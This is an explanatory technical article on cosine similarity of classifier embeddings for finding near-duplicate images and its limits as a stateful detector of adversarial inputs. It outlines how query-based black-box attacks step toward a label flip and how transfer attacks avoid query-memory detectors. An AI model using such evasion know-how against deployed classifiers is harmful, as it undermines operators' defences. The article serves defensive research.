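# Cosine similarity of penultimate-layer embeddings as a test for near-identical images, and its limits in detecting adversarial inputs

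## Near-duplicate images, embeddings and adversarial inputs

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "dog" or "airplane". Before producing the label, the network turns the picture into an embedding, a list of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, and pictures that look alike tend to get similar embeddings. Engineers can therefore take a trained classifier, ignore its labels, and compare two pictures by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. This cosine similarity is usually close to 1 for two versions of the same photograph. Photo-sharing sites use such scores to find copies. Security researchers use them to detect people trying to fool a classifier, who often send it one picture many times with tiny changes. Harmless users do this too, and the score alone can't separate the two groups because it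 measures only how similar the pictures are.

### From pixels to a label

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) represents the network's input image, with height h, width w and c colour channels, as a vector of h × w × c numbers between 0 and 1. Its tests use CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of 60,000 images in ten classes. Each image is 32 pixels high and 32 wide with three colour channels, so its vector has 3,072 numbers.

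The network passes these numbers through a stack of layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and puts every sum through a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights over many labelled examples to reduce the network's errors. In many image networks, most of the layers are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a small window across its input and computes the same weighted sum at every position, so its output is a set of grids, each recording where some pattern occurs and how strongly. *Visualizing Deep Similarity Networks* (2019) describes a common design in which the convolutional layers end with C grids of K rows and K columns. A pooling step then reduces each grid to one number, often its average, which leaves a vector of C numbers.

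Only one linear step follows the penultimate layer. In the notation of *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020), the layers before the last one together compute a function h(x), which turns an image x into a vector of p numbers. The final layer multiplies that vector by a weight matrix W and adds a vector b, so W h(x) + b has one entry per class. The predicted label is the class with the largest entry.

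The relevant embedding here is the vector h(x), which has more than one name in the literature. Papyan and colleagues call it the last-layer activations, because they count the linear classifier separately. *On The Distribution of Penultimate Activations of Classification Networks* (2021) counts the classifier as the last layer, so it calls the same vector the penultimate activations. The classifier's class scores are the logits. The word "embedding" is also used more broadly. *The challenge of representation learning* (2023) takes an embedding from every convolutional and fully connected layer of each network it studies, and compares images layer by layer.

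An encoder is the network, or part of a network, that computes the embedding. Some systems use the penultimate layer of a trained classifier unchanged, while others modify it. Chen and colleagues took a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, replaced its final layer with a new layer of 256 outputs, and trained the result further so that a picture and a rotated or brightened version of it would have similar embeddings. Because an encoder like theirs is trained to match altered pictures and a plain classifier is not, its success is only indirect evidence of how well a plain classifier's embeddings would work.

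### A cosine worked by hand

For two embeddings u and v, the cosine similarity is the inner product divided by the product of the lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and two pictures gave u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3). The inner product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Each vector has length √(9 + 16) = 5, so the cosine is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. If v were (6, 8) instead, it would lie five units from u, but the cosine would be exactly 1 because the two vectors point the same way and the formula ignores length. A vector at right angles to u, such as (4, −3), gives a cosine of 0.

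Some systems report the distance between embeddings instead of their similarity. For vectors scaled to length 1, ranking images by smallest straight-line distance gives the same order as ranking them by highest cosine, because the squared distance equals 2 − 2 cos(u, v), or 0.08 in the example above. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, scaled their embeddings this way and measured straight-line distance.

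Cosine similarity of embeddings is also commonly used outside security. *An Automated Engineering Assistant* (2019) describes a system that applied it to technical drawings of mechanical seals, using embeddings of 64 numbers from a ResNet-50 network. In the ranked examples, the score seemed to change with small differences that matter to an engineer, such as a changed lip on the seal, but very little with large differences in shading. This is roughly the desired behavior, though a few drawings are weak evidence.

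### Four kinds of alike images

People mean different things when they call two images similar, and a detector can work well for one kind of similarity and poorly for another.

Douze, Tolias and colleagues (2021) point out in *The 2021 Image Similarity Dataset and Challenge* that comparing short fingerprints of files, such as MD5 hashes, is enough to find bit-for-bit copies without a neural network. This method fails if anything in the file changes.

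Edited copies are made from one source image by cropping it, resizing it, shifting its colours, adding a logo, pasting it into a collage or taking a screenshot of it. Douze and colleagues call the mildest cases near-exact duplicates, where the change is almost invisible to a person, and give distortion from image compression as their example.

Separate shots of one scene don't share a source file, and the subject, light or camera position changes between them. Morra and Lamberti (2019), in *Benchmarking unsupervised near-duplicate image detection*, use the established terms "non-identical near-duplicates" for these shots and "identical near-duplicates" for edits of one file. They note that separate shots are harder to detect and that the category is more subjective, since there is no exact limit on how far a camera may move before the scene counts as a different one.

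The loosest case is a pair of images showing different objects of the same class, such as photographs of two different dogs. They belong on the list, although they are not duplicates, because training a classifier to give both photographs the same label pushes it towards treating them alike.

A photograph of a printed photograph shares its source image with the original but is also a fresh capture of a physical object, an overlap between categories that Douze and colleagues mention. Researchers also disagree about which images count as near-duplicates. *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (2022) counts two images as copies only if they come from the same two-dimensional source. Barz and Denzler similarly require that both come from a single camera shot. Morra and Lamberti accept every picture of the same scene or object because their work concerned insurance fraud, where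 a dishonest claimant can photograph the same damage again as easily as edit an old picture of it. For judging a stream of pictures sent to a classifier, the most useful definition falls between these and covers any edited, re-encoded or slightly changed version of another image, as well as a second shot of the same scene taken moments apart.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Chen and colleagues give the usual definition for a natural image x, a modified image x′ and a classifier f. The distance d(x, x′) must be smaller than some small number ε, and the labels f(x) and f(x′) must differ. In their experiments ε was 0.05, so no colour value could change by more than a twentieth of its full range, and a person would still easily recognise a dog in the modified image.

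Of the four kinds of likeness, an adversarial example of this sort is an edited copy, often a near-exact one, as is a photograph that a phone has compressed a second time. Compression software discards detail by a fixed procedure, while an attacker searches for a change that flips the label. Closeness alone cannot show whether an image is hostile, largely because it does not show how the change was made.

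An attacker's search method depends on their access to the model. An attacker who has the model's weights can privately calculate which small change to an image would do the most damage (a white-box attack). If the classifier runs as an online service, the attacker cannot see the weights and can only submit images and read the answers (a black-box attack). NIST (2025), the US standards institute, divides attacks that query such a service into score-based attacks, where the answer includes the model's confidence, and decision-based attacks, where the answer is only a label.

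Both of these are query-based attacks, most of which follow a similar procedure. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides it into three steps. First, the attacker makes a batch of copies of the current image, adds a little random noise to each, submits them all, and uses the answers to work out which direction of change leads towards a wrong label. Second, the attacker moves the image a short way in that direction. Third, in some attacks, the attacker blends the new image with the original, trying one mixture after another to find one close to the boundary where the label changes. The cycle then repeats from the new image.

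Nearly every image the attacker submits in this procedure is a small variation on an earlier one. Chen and colleagues say this is because each move from one candidate to the next is small, and because the attacker can only learn the model's behaviour around a candidate by sampling points near it. The second reason is harder to avoid. Samples far from the candidate give a poor estimate of the model's behaviour at the candidate, so an attacker who spreads the queries out loses accuracy. Li and colleagues put the number of queries needed for a successful attack at hundreds to thousands.

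A transfer attack avoids searching on the target. The attacker trains or obtains another model for the same task, called a surrogate, uses full access to its weights to build the adversarial example, and sends the finished image to the target. This can work because an image that fools one network often fools another, even one with a different design or different training data. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) note in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* that the surrogate's training data must closely resemble the target's, and that the surrogate is expensive to build if the target was trained on a large and varied collection. When the attack works, the target's operator may receive a single hostile image with nothing to compare it to. However, some attackers train the surrogate on the target's own answers, as NIST notes, and collecting those answers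 also takes queries.

### Two questions for a detector

A defender can ask either of two questions about an incoming image to detect these attacks, and researchers do not always distinguish between them.

Some detectors judge each image individually, checking whether it looks abnormal compared with a set of clean images or a statistical summary of them. Such a detector could in principle catch a transfer attack on its only query. But NIST reports that researchers have bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and it cites later work that found detection to be as difficult as building a classifier that resists the attack.

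A detector can also check whether an image is too close to one that somebody sent before. This requires a memory of past queries, so the approach is called stateful detection. The detector does not need to recognise an adversarial image, because Chen and colleagues, who proposed the approach, describe their aim as detecting the process that generates one. They accept that the approach will miss a transfer attack that never searches on the target, since there is no such process to detect.

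Whether a high cosine similarity is a warning sign depends on which images the new one is compared with. A score of 0.98 against clean reference images is reassuring because it places the new image among normal ones, but the same score against earlier queries suggests a possible attack.

Someone must choose a threshold. For near-identical images, it is the similarity above which the system declares two images near-identical. Systems that measure distance instead flag images below the threshold. Two rates describe how well the choice works. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of attack inputs that the system flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Lowering the similarity threshold can only raise both rates or leave them unchanged. A detection rate is therefore almost meaningless without its false positive rate, since a system that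 flags every image has a detection rate of 100%.

A false positive rate per image can't be compared directly with one per sequence of queries. Chen and colleagues set their threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the images if the whole training set arrived as queries in random order. At that rate, a service that receives a million harmless queries a day would raise a thousand false alarms daily. Lee and colleagues instead consider whole sequences, asking first whether a sequence contains an attack and then which of its queries belong to the attack.

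### Where harmless near-duplicates come from

The 0.1% figure is based on the assumption that harmless queries resemble random draws from a varied collection, but many do not. Neighbouring video frames barely differ, and a fixed camera over a car park produces much the same picture all night. Lee and colleagues name stills from closed-circuit television as harmless queries that a similarity-based detector may flag as an attack.

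People taking photographs by hand also produce near-duplicates, on a smaller scale, when they shoot bursts or take the same holiday picture several times. The insurance collection that Morra and Lamberti studied holds 201,961 images from 22,327 claims, about nine per claim, and the images within a claim generally include several of the same room or object. They also examined a public collection of one million Flickr photographs. After removing exact copies, they counted 18,299 pairs of separate shots of one scene, about four times as many as the 4,672 pairs of edited copies.

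Re-uploading creates more near-duplicates. Users save a picture from one platform and post it on another, which compresses it again, or they share a screenshot that includes the buttons and comments around the picture. Near-duplicates are numerous enough that Pinterest built a system to find them among 8 billion images. *Evolution of a Web-Scale Near Duplicate Image Detection System* (Gusev and Xu, 2022) describes that system.

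Even image collections assembled with some care contain near-duplicates. Barz and Denzler compared embeddings by cosine distance and found that about 3.3% of the test images in CIFAR-10 and about 10% of those in CIFAR-100 had duplicates, mostly in the training set. They judged that a distance threshold would catch most of the duplicates but also produce many false positives, so a person inspected the closest pairs one at a time.

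## What the penultimate layer keeps and what it discards

### One photograph through ResNet-50

ResNet-50 is a 50-layer convolutional network that many engineers use as a ready-made encoder, usually with weights from training on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Panchenko, Bozhok and Kubytskyi (2026) describe the usual way to prepare an image for the network in *Multi-Level CNN Feature Fusion from ResNet50 for Near-Duplicate Image Detection*. Software decodes the file into red, green and blue values, shrinks the picture to 224 × 224 pixels and rescales the values in each colour channel, so the network receives 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. A phone photograph has millions of pixels, so most of its fine detail is lost before the first layer.

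The convolutional layers form four stages, which produce progressively more grids at coarser resolutions, from 256 grids of 56 × 56 cells in the first stage to 2,048 grids of 7 × 7 cells in the last. Global average pooling then replaces each of these final grids with the mean of its 49 cells, which gives the 2,048 numbers of the embedding h(x). None of them can be negative, because the step before pooling turns negative values into zeros. The final step computes 1,000 class scores as W h(x) + b, where W is a 1,000 × 2,048 matrix.

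Pooling discards the positions of the 49 cells in a grid, since rearranging them doesn't change their mean. As a result, h(x) can show that fur is present but only vaguely where. Some layout survives because each cell in the last stage responds to a large area, and a learned pattern can itself be an arrangement, such as two eyes above a nose. The embedding also has about 73 times fewer numbers than the input, so many different pictures must have nearly the same embedding, and training mostly determines which ones do.

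### The equivalent vector in transformers and CLIP

A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and computes an embedding for each one. DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on 142 million unlabeled images, adds one more vector called the class token (*iDocV2*, 2026). This token collects information from the whole picture, and its value after the final layer takes the place of h(x). The token has 768 numbers in the version of DINOv2 tested in *Which Dwarf Is This?* (2026).

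CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. Users normally take the projected image embedding, which a final linear layer produces by mapping the picture into the same space as the text. This embedding has 512 numbers in the two CLIP models that *Which Dwarf Is This?* covers. Although it comes from the final layer, it does the same job as h(x) because CLIP has no fixed list of classes to score. Unlike ResNet-50's vectors, CLIP's image and text vectors can contain negative numbers, and this affects the range of their cosines.

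### Why engineers choose a late layer

Comparing pixels directly fails on changes a person would barely notice. If a row of six pixels alternates between black and white, 0 1 0 1 0 1, shifting it by one pixel gives 1 0 1 0 1 0, and every pixel changes by the largest possible amount. A small filter that outputs 1 wherever brightness rises from one pixel to the next, and 0 elsewhere, is less sensitive to the shift. If the row wraps around at its ends, the filter outputs 1 at three of the six positions in both versions, so the pooled average is 0.5 both times. In real networks the averages don't match exactly because the networks skip positions between stages, but averaging still removes much of the effect of a small shift.

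Training adds more tolerance because engineers usually train a classifier on cropped, flipped and recoloured versions of each picture, all with the same label. In their search for duplicates, Barz and Denzler trained a small network on the CIFAR training images with such alterations, and expected its features to change little under the edits that typically produce near-duplicates. This tolerance is probably strongest for alterations that resemble the ones used in training.

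Late embeddings also need little storage. An embedding of 2,048 numbers, at four bytes each, takes up about 8 kilobytes, so a million pictures need about 8 gigabytes. Embeddings can be compressed further with some loss of accuracy. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026), a benchmark of methods for recognising registered media, reduced a small DINOv2 model's embedding from 12,288 bits to 256, and the share of altered pictures detected fell from 61.2% to 51.9%.

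The weights of all these encoders are free to download. An operator who already runs a classifier doesn't need a second network, because the classifier computes h(x) every time it labels an image.

Cosma and Finke (2026), in *RULER*, give a more explicit argument for this layer. They use penultimate-layer cosine similarity to check whether a record has left traces after machine unlearning, the removal of particular training records from a model. They reason that the penultimate layer holds the network's last and most abstract description of a record. Earlier layers respond to low-level features that many records share, while the output layer reduces everything to class scores and loses the geometry. They chose cosine similarity because it gives one number per record and ignores vector length, which makes datasets easier to compare. The main alternative, centred kernel alignment, summarises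 a whole set of records at once.

This is an argument from principle, and most of their experiments use tabular data with embeddings of 128 numbers, so it needs separate support for images. The point about earlier layers is also less convincing for near-duplicates. Although many pictures share edges and textures, a faint watermark is also made of them, and a network may discard it by the last layer because it is irrelevant to the class. Cosma and Finke add that one of their metrics may miss memorisation that does not affect the geometry of the embeddings, a limitation shared by any detector based on embedding similarity.

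### Neural collapse and images of one class

A classifier trained to separate dogs from cats doesn't need to separate one dog from another. Even after the network labels every training picture correctly, the usual training loss, cross-entropy, keeps falling as the score of the correct class moves further ahead of the rest. Papyan and colleagues studied this late period of training in 480 networks, covering three designs and seven datasets, which they trained for 300 passes through the data on ImageNet and 350 on the other datasets.

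In neural collapse, the spread of embeddings within each class shrinks towards zero, so all the training pictures of dogs end up close to one point, the class mean. The class means themselves become equally long and spread out as evenly as possible. After subtracting the average of all embeddings, the cosine between any two class means approaches −1/(C − 1) for C classes, or −1/9 for ten. The rows of the final layer's weight matrix W line up with the class means, and the classifier ends up choosing the class whose mean is nearest.

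As the spread within a class shrinks, near-duplicates become harder to distinguish from other images of the same class. Suppose the embedding of each dog image is the sum of a class mean of length 10 and an individual part of length 3, and that the individual parts for two different dogs are at right angles to the mean and to each other. The cosine similarity between the two embeddings is then 100/109, or about 0.92. If training shrinks the individual parts to length 1, the similarity rises to 100/101, or about 0.99. A recompressed copy of the first image would still be more similar to it than the second image is, but by less than 0.01.

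Complete collapse is probably rare in the encoders people use. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports that in the original measurements, the ratio of within-class to between-class variance was around 0.0001 for handwritten digits but above 1 for the hardest ImageNet case. In its own ImageNet experiments, the spread within a class averaged about 0.33 times the length of the class mean. Putting that ratio into the example above gives a cosine of about 0.90 between two images of the same class. This estimate is rough because the individual parts of real embeddings are not all at right angles.

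Other tests also found limits to collapse. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence of it in ResNet-50 during training runs of ordinary length on two image datasets. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that a ResNet-18 whose embeddings collapsed on the CIFAR-10 training images did not show the same collapse on test images. The second result matters more for detection, because a detector mostly compares images the network was not trained on.

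*Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) reports that in small trained networks, the standard measure of within-class spread fell by a factor of a hundred to a thousand, while a topological measure of within-class variability rose. Some information about individual pictures may therefore survive inside a tight cluster. A fixed cosine threshold would probably miss it, but a ranking of neighbours or a comparison trained for the purpose might detect it.

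### How well classifier embeddings find near-duplicates

Morra and Lamberti tested embeddings that were subject to only this partial pull. One of their methods sums the cells of each grid in the last convolutional layer of an ImageNet classifier. For a ResNet, this is almost h(x), because a sum differs from an average only by a constant factor. However, they also "whitened" the vectors, rescaling them to even out the variation in different directions.

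To make the test hard, they matched each of several thousand query pictures that had no known near-duplicate with the most similar picture in a pool of 70,000 or 80,000 others. They measured how well distance separated true near-duplicate pairs from these lookalike pairs, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC). AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen true pair is closer than a randomly chosen lookalike pair, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

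A ResNet-101 classifier scored 0.961 on edited copies in the Flickr collection but only 0.518 on the insurance photographs. Most near-duplicates in the insurance collection are separate shots, some from very different viewpoints, and many of its rooms and buildings look similar. The insurance score fell to 0.397 in a harder version that used the 10,000 closest lookalike pairs overall, which means that lookalikes were usually closer together than true near-duplicates. Many of the difficult lookalikes in the Flickr collection showed popular subjects such as sunsets and cats. This fits the idea that different pictures of one subject have similar embeddings, though these pictures also look alike.

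Morra and Lamberti also tested a network that other researchers had trained further for retrieval, using photographs of landmarks, so that pictures of the same landmark would be closer to each other than to pictures of another. This training raised the insurance score from 0.518 to 0.891, but on the harder lookalikes the network scored 0.381, slightly worse than the plain classifier. Its best result was on Flickr, where it found 96% of near-duplicate pairs at a false positive rate of 1.43 per million pairs. That rate is a lower bound projected from the lookalikes.

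The CIFAR search could miss duplicates for a different reason. The person checking the closest pairs stopped after 20 consecutive pairs of plainly different pictures, so any duplicates that the embedding ranked after that point went uncounted. Barz and Denzler found 286 duplicates between the CIFAR-10 test and training sets this way, and 891 for CIFAR-100. They mention that another group had put the share of duplicated CIFAR-10 test images at 8%, more than twice their own figure. The two groups may have defined duplicates differently, but the stopping rule could also explain part of the gap.

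### Adding earlier layers

Panchenko and colleagues tested whether earlier layers hold useful detail that the last layer loses. They used photographs from property listings in three tasks: 10,000 pairs of near-identical pictures that might differ by a watermark, border or slight crop; 12,500 pairs of room photographs from different angles; and 8,800 pairs of floor plans. People labelled each pair, and about half of the training pairs were duplicates. The researchers kept all pairs from one listing and image category in the same part of the data, so the method was tested on listings it had not been trained on.

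The method pools the first, second and fourth stages of ResNet-50 separately and joins the results into one vector of 2,816 numbers (256 + 512 + 2,048). A small trained network then compares two such vectors and predicts whether the images match. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged pairs that are real duplicates with the share of real duplicates that are flagged, and equal 1 only when both shares are 100%.

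| Embedding and comparison | Near-identical photographs | Rooms | Floor plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penultimate layer, cosine and threshold | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| First stage, trained comparison | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Second stage, trained comparison | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Fourth stage, trained comparison | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| All three stages, trained comparison | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

The main result, 0.96 against 0.85 on near-identical photographs, reflects changes to both the layers and the method of comparison. The fourth stage after pooling is the penultimate layer, so the fourth row of the table separates the two effects. Replacing the cosine with a trained comparison adds only 0.01 to 0.02, while including the earlier stages adds another 0.07 to 0.09. The penultimate layer is still the best single layer in every task, which supports Cosma and Finke on that point, but it loses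 information that the earlier stages keep.

A plain cosine on the joined vector might not improve as much, because it can't learn which of the 2,816 numbers matter, as a trained comparison can. The balanced pairs also make the test easier than most real uses. In a large stream of pictures, almost all pairs are unrelated, so even a small error rate on those would produce more false matches than real ones.

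### Encoders trained to recognise copies

If class labels cause the crowding, training without them might prevent it. SimCLR, a self-supervised method, makes two altered versions of each picture and trains a network to give them similar embeddings, separate from those of other pictures. DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, also trains without labels. In *Towards Image Copy Detection at E-Commerce Scale*, Prabhakaran, Kulshreshtha and colleagues compared SimCLR and DINO with an ordinary classifier and two encoders trained to find copies, SSCD and DTML.

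| Encoder | ImageNet accuracy | DISC2021 (advanced edits) | Copydays (mild and strong edits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTML | 65.4% | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| SSCD | 55.2% | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| DINO | 77.4% | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| SimCLR | 60.7% | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Ordinary classifier | 76.2% | 0.12 | 0.80 |

The last two columns give micro average precision, which is calculated by ranking the candidate pairs from all queries in a single list by similarity. It is higher when true copies are nearer the top, so an encoder does well only if its similarity scores are comparable across queries. This is difficult on DISC2021, the collection from the 2021 challenge, because only 10,000 of its 50,000 queries are copies of any of the million reference images.

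SimCLR did hardly better than the classifier, so removing the labels is not enough. *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*, which introduced SSCD, shows SimCLR matching pictures because both contain similar grass. SSCD starts from SimCLR and adds a term to the training loss that penalises an embedding z for being close to its nearest neighbour from a different picture:

−(1/N) Σ log(min ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖)

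For each of the N pictures in a batch, the term takes the logarithm of the distance from its embedding to the nearest unrelated one. The logarithm makes the penalty steep when that distance is very small, so training spreads the embeddings out. On DISC2021, this term alone raised micro average precision from 33.0 to 50.4 out of 100. Increasing its weight improved copy detection but reduced accuracy at classifying ImageNet pictures from the same embeddings. This is good evidence that the two tasks conflict, since placing all dog photographs close together helps a classifier but makes it harder for a copy detector to tell them apart.

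The pooling step also affects what the embedding keeps. Instead of taking a plain average, SSCD cubes the value in each cell, averages the cubes and takes the cube root, so a strong response in one small area counts for more. Changing only the pooling raised a SimCLR encoder's score from 13.1 to 21.5. Some of what the standard embedding loses is therefore still present in the 7 × 7 grids, and the plain average dilutes it.

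Papadakis and Addicam (2021), in *Producing augmentation-invariant embeddings from real-life imagery*, still trained networks to classify, but treated each training picture as its own class, with edited versions of it as the examples. A single network had up to 1.8 million classes. Because training pulls embeddings towards their class mean, it then gathers copies of the same picture, as a copy detector needs. Their system, which combined several networks, scored 0.59 on the challenge's final test and took second place.

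Prabhakaran and colleagues at Amazon designed DTML to serve both purposes. Its training places copies of a picture closest together, other pictures of the same class further away, and pictures of other classes further still. In the table, DTML beats SSCD at both tasks, although it classifies less accurately than an ordinary classifier. These figures are more reliable as a ranking than as absolute scores. The SSCD paper reports 0.32 for DINO and between 0.50 and 0.62 for versions of SSCD built on ResNet-50, all higher than the corresponding scores in the Amazon table.

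DISC2021 may also exaggerate the advantage of specialised encoders. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* notes that the benchmark's queries were made with the same image-editing library used in training some of these encoders. Their lead was still meaningful but much narrower on a separate collection of 98,985 product pictures. At a rate of one false match per ten million pairs, the winner of the 2021 challenge detected 75.5% of altered pictures, SSCD 71.2% and the small general-purpose DINOv2 model 61.2%.

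The gap also depends on how heavy the edits are. An ordinary classifier scores 0.80 on Copydays and 0.12 on DISC2021, where a copy may be a small part of a collage or sit under text and stickers. The queries in an attack are usually much more alike than those copies and their originals, so most of these encoders would probably give them high similarity scores. When detecting attacks, the choice of encoder probably has more effect on how many unrelated pictures also score highly. A copy-detection encoder should reduce those false matches, but it is also better at matching harmless copies.

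Copy-detection encoders also make false matches. *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* warns that its encoder, SSCD, may treat separate photographs of one landmark as copies and is imprecise on text-only images. *MONET* (2026) used SSCD on a collection of training images to remove 5.22 million near-duplicates that a simpler fingerprint had missed, but found false matches among pictures built from a shared template. Large systems therefore often use the embedding only to make a shortlist. In *Tracing Copied Pixels and Regularizing Patch Affinity in Copy Detection* (2026), an embedding narrowed a million reference pictures to 400 candidates while retaining 94.3% of the true matches. A second network, which compares pictures in pairs, then cut the list to 10 and still retained 93.4%.

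## What cosine similarity measures on these embeddings

### Scores, angles and distances

The encoder determines which pictures end up close together, and the cosine turns that closeness into a score. The cosine also discards information, because it keeps only the direction of each embedding. For vectors of length 1, whose squared distance is 2 − 2 cos(u, v), each score corresponds to one angle and one straight-line distance:

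| Cosine similarity | Angle | Distance between unit vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 2.6° | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 8.1° | 0.14 |
| 0.95 | 18.2° | 0.32 |
| 0.90 | 25.8° | 0.45 |
| 0.75 | 41.4° | 0.71 |
| 0 | 90° | 1.41 |

Cosine similarity changes little with the angle between two embeddings when that angle is small. For small angles, 1 − cos is roughly half the square of the angle in radians, so moving from 0.99 to 0.999 cuts the gap to 1 by a factor of ten but the angle by a factor of only about three. Two embeddings more than five degrees apart can still have a similarity that rounds to 1.00, so systems that compare nearly identical images need to keep several decimal places.

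### What the length carries

In a classifier, the length of the embedding affects how confident the prediction is. If we ignore the constant b, doubling h(x) doubles every class score W h(x). For example, softmax converts scores of 2 and 1 for two classes to probabilities of 73% and 27%. Doubling the embedding gives scores of 4 and 2, and probabilities of 88% and 12%. The label is the same and the cosine between the two embeddings is exactly 1, but the classifier's confidence has changed.

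*On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) found a similar link in encoders trained without labels. Embedding length correlated with how novel an image was, how accurately the network classified it, and how much people agreed on its label. The paper measured agreement using about 50 human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image.

Discarding length is usually sensible when comparing two pictures. Feng and Watanabe (2026), in *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?*, argue that cosine suits comparisons whose two sides are interchangeable, while length helps when they have different roles, such as a search query and a document. This rule held in all six kinds of task they examined, although most of their experiments were on text retrieval. Two pictures in a duplicate search are interchangeable, so the rule favours cosine. The discarded length could be useful, however,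 to a detector that checks whether a single image looks abnormal.

### Why unrelated pictures rarely score near zero

If embeddings of 512 numbers pointed in random directions, the cosine similarity between two unrelated pictures would average 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√512, or about 0.04.

Scores between embeddings of real images are much higher. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared every pair among 5,000 photographs of everyday scenes from the MSCOCO dataset, about 12.5 million pairs. Penultimate-layer embeddings from a ResNet-18 classifier had a mean cosine similarity of 0.56 and a minimum of 0.23. For CLIP's vision transformer, the mean was 0.47 and the minimum was 0.05.

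A ResNet's embedding contains no negative numbers, so the cosine can't be negative, and it is 0 only if no feature is active in both pictures. (Liang and colleagues list ResNet-18 as lacking a final step that removes negative values. This is probably a mistake, since every block in the standard design ends with one.) But CLIP's embeddings do contain negative numbers and their average cosine is nearly as high, so the high averages must have a more general cause.

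That cause is a mean vector that all the embeddings share. Suppose each embedding is the sum of this vector m and an individual part, and that the individual parts of unrelated pictures are at right angles to m and to each other. The inner product of two embeddings is then |m|². If s² is the variance around the mean, that is, the average squared length of the individual parts, then each embedding has a squared length of about |m|² + s², and

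cos ≈ |m|² / (|m|² + s²)

With |m|² = 3 and s² = 1, unrelated pictures score 0.75. This baseline is the share of squared length that all pictures have in common, which would be 56% for the ResNet-18 above. Pictures of one class crowd together for the same reason, with the class mean in place of m.

Setting negative values to zero is enough to give embeddings a shared positive mean. If each entry were drawn at random from a standard normal distribution and negative draws were set to zero, the entries would have a mean of about 0.40 and a mean square of 0.5. The baseline cosine similarity would then be 0.40²/0.5, or about 0.32.

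More layers raise the baseline. Liang and colleagues proved that a wide layer that has random weights and sets negative values to zero very probably raises the cosine between two inputs, unless their directions are already very close. They also found that an untrained ResNet with random weights gave an average cosine of 0.99. The baseline was high even when the inputs were random noise. The network's design therefore produces much of the effect, and training on real pictures reduces it.

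Not every image network has this problem. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) measured the average cosine similarity between random pairs of vectors from ImageNet pictures at each layer of several vision transformers. The average was clearly raised at some layers in most of the models, but it was low throughout ViT, and MiT also seemed largely unaffected. An operator therefore has to measure the baseline for the encoder in use, which requires only a sample of unrelated pictures.

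### Subtracting the mean

One correction is to subtract m from every embedding before computing the cosine. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) did this with DINOv2 embeddings, and the average cosine between cluster centres fell from 0.298 to −0.001. The values would probably differ for single pictures, but the correction works the same way.

In the example with |m|² = 3 and s² = 1, if the individual parts of two pictures have a cosine of c, their full embeddings have a cosine of 0.75 + 0.25c. Subtracting the mean lowers the score of unrelated pictures from 0.75 to 0, but lowers that of a near-duplicate pair with c = 0.95 only from about 0.99 to 0.95. A detector threshold of 0.95 on the original scores corresponds to 0.80 on the corrected ones.

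Subtracting the mean makes the scores easier to read, but in this idealised case it does not change the order of the pairs, so a detector with a correctly converted threshold would flag the same pairs as before. It can improve detection only when the embeddings differ in length or in the size of their component along m. Real embeddings do differ in these ways, but the gain may be much smaller than the wider spread of scores suggests.

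The mean also has to come from pictures like the ones being compared. If an operator computes it from holiday photographs and then receives frames from one car park camera, the frames' embeddings will still share a large component from the tarmac, the fence and the camera angle, so their scores will remain high.

A raised baseline is also different from anisotropy, which strictly means that the embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others. Many researchers have measured anisotropy by the average cosine of random pairs, but *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) explains why this is wrong. The average is 0 for any data centred on the origin, whatever its shape. If the centred embeddings all lay along a single line, every pair would score 1 or −1, and the average could still be 0. Subtracting the mean removes the raised baseline but not the anisotropy.

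### The rescaling argument

There is a more basic objection to cosine similarity, which is that it depends on how the network happens to scale its features. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) made this argument in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* It carries over to the final layer of a classifier as follows. Multiply each feature in h by its own constant and divide the matching column of W by the same constant. If D is the diagonal matrix of these constants, then

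W h = (W D⁻¹)(D h)

Every class score stays the same, but the embedding is now D h, and its cosines with other embeddings are different.

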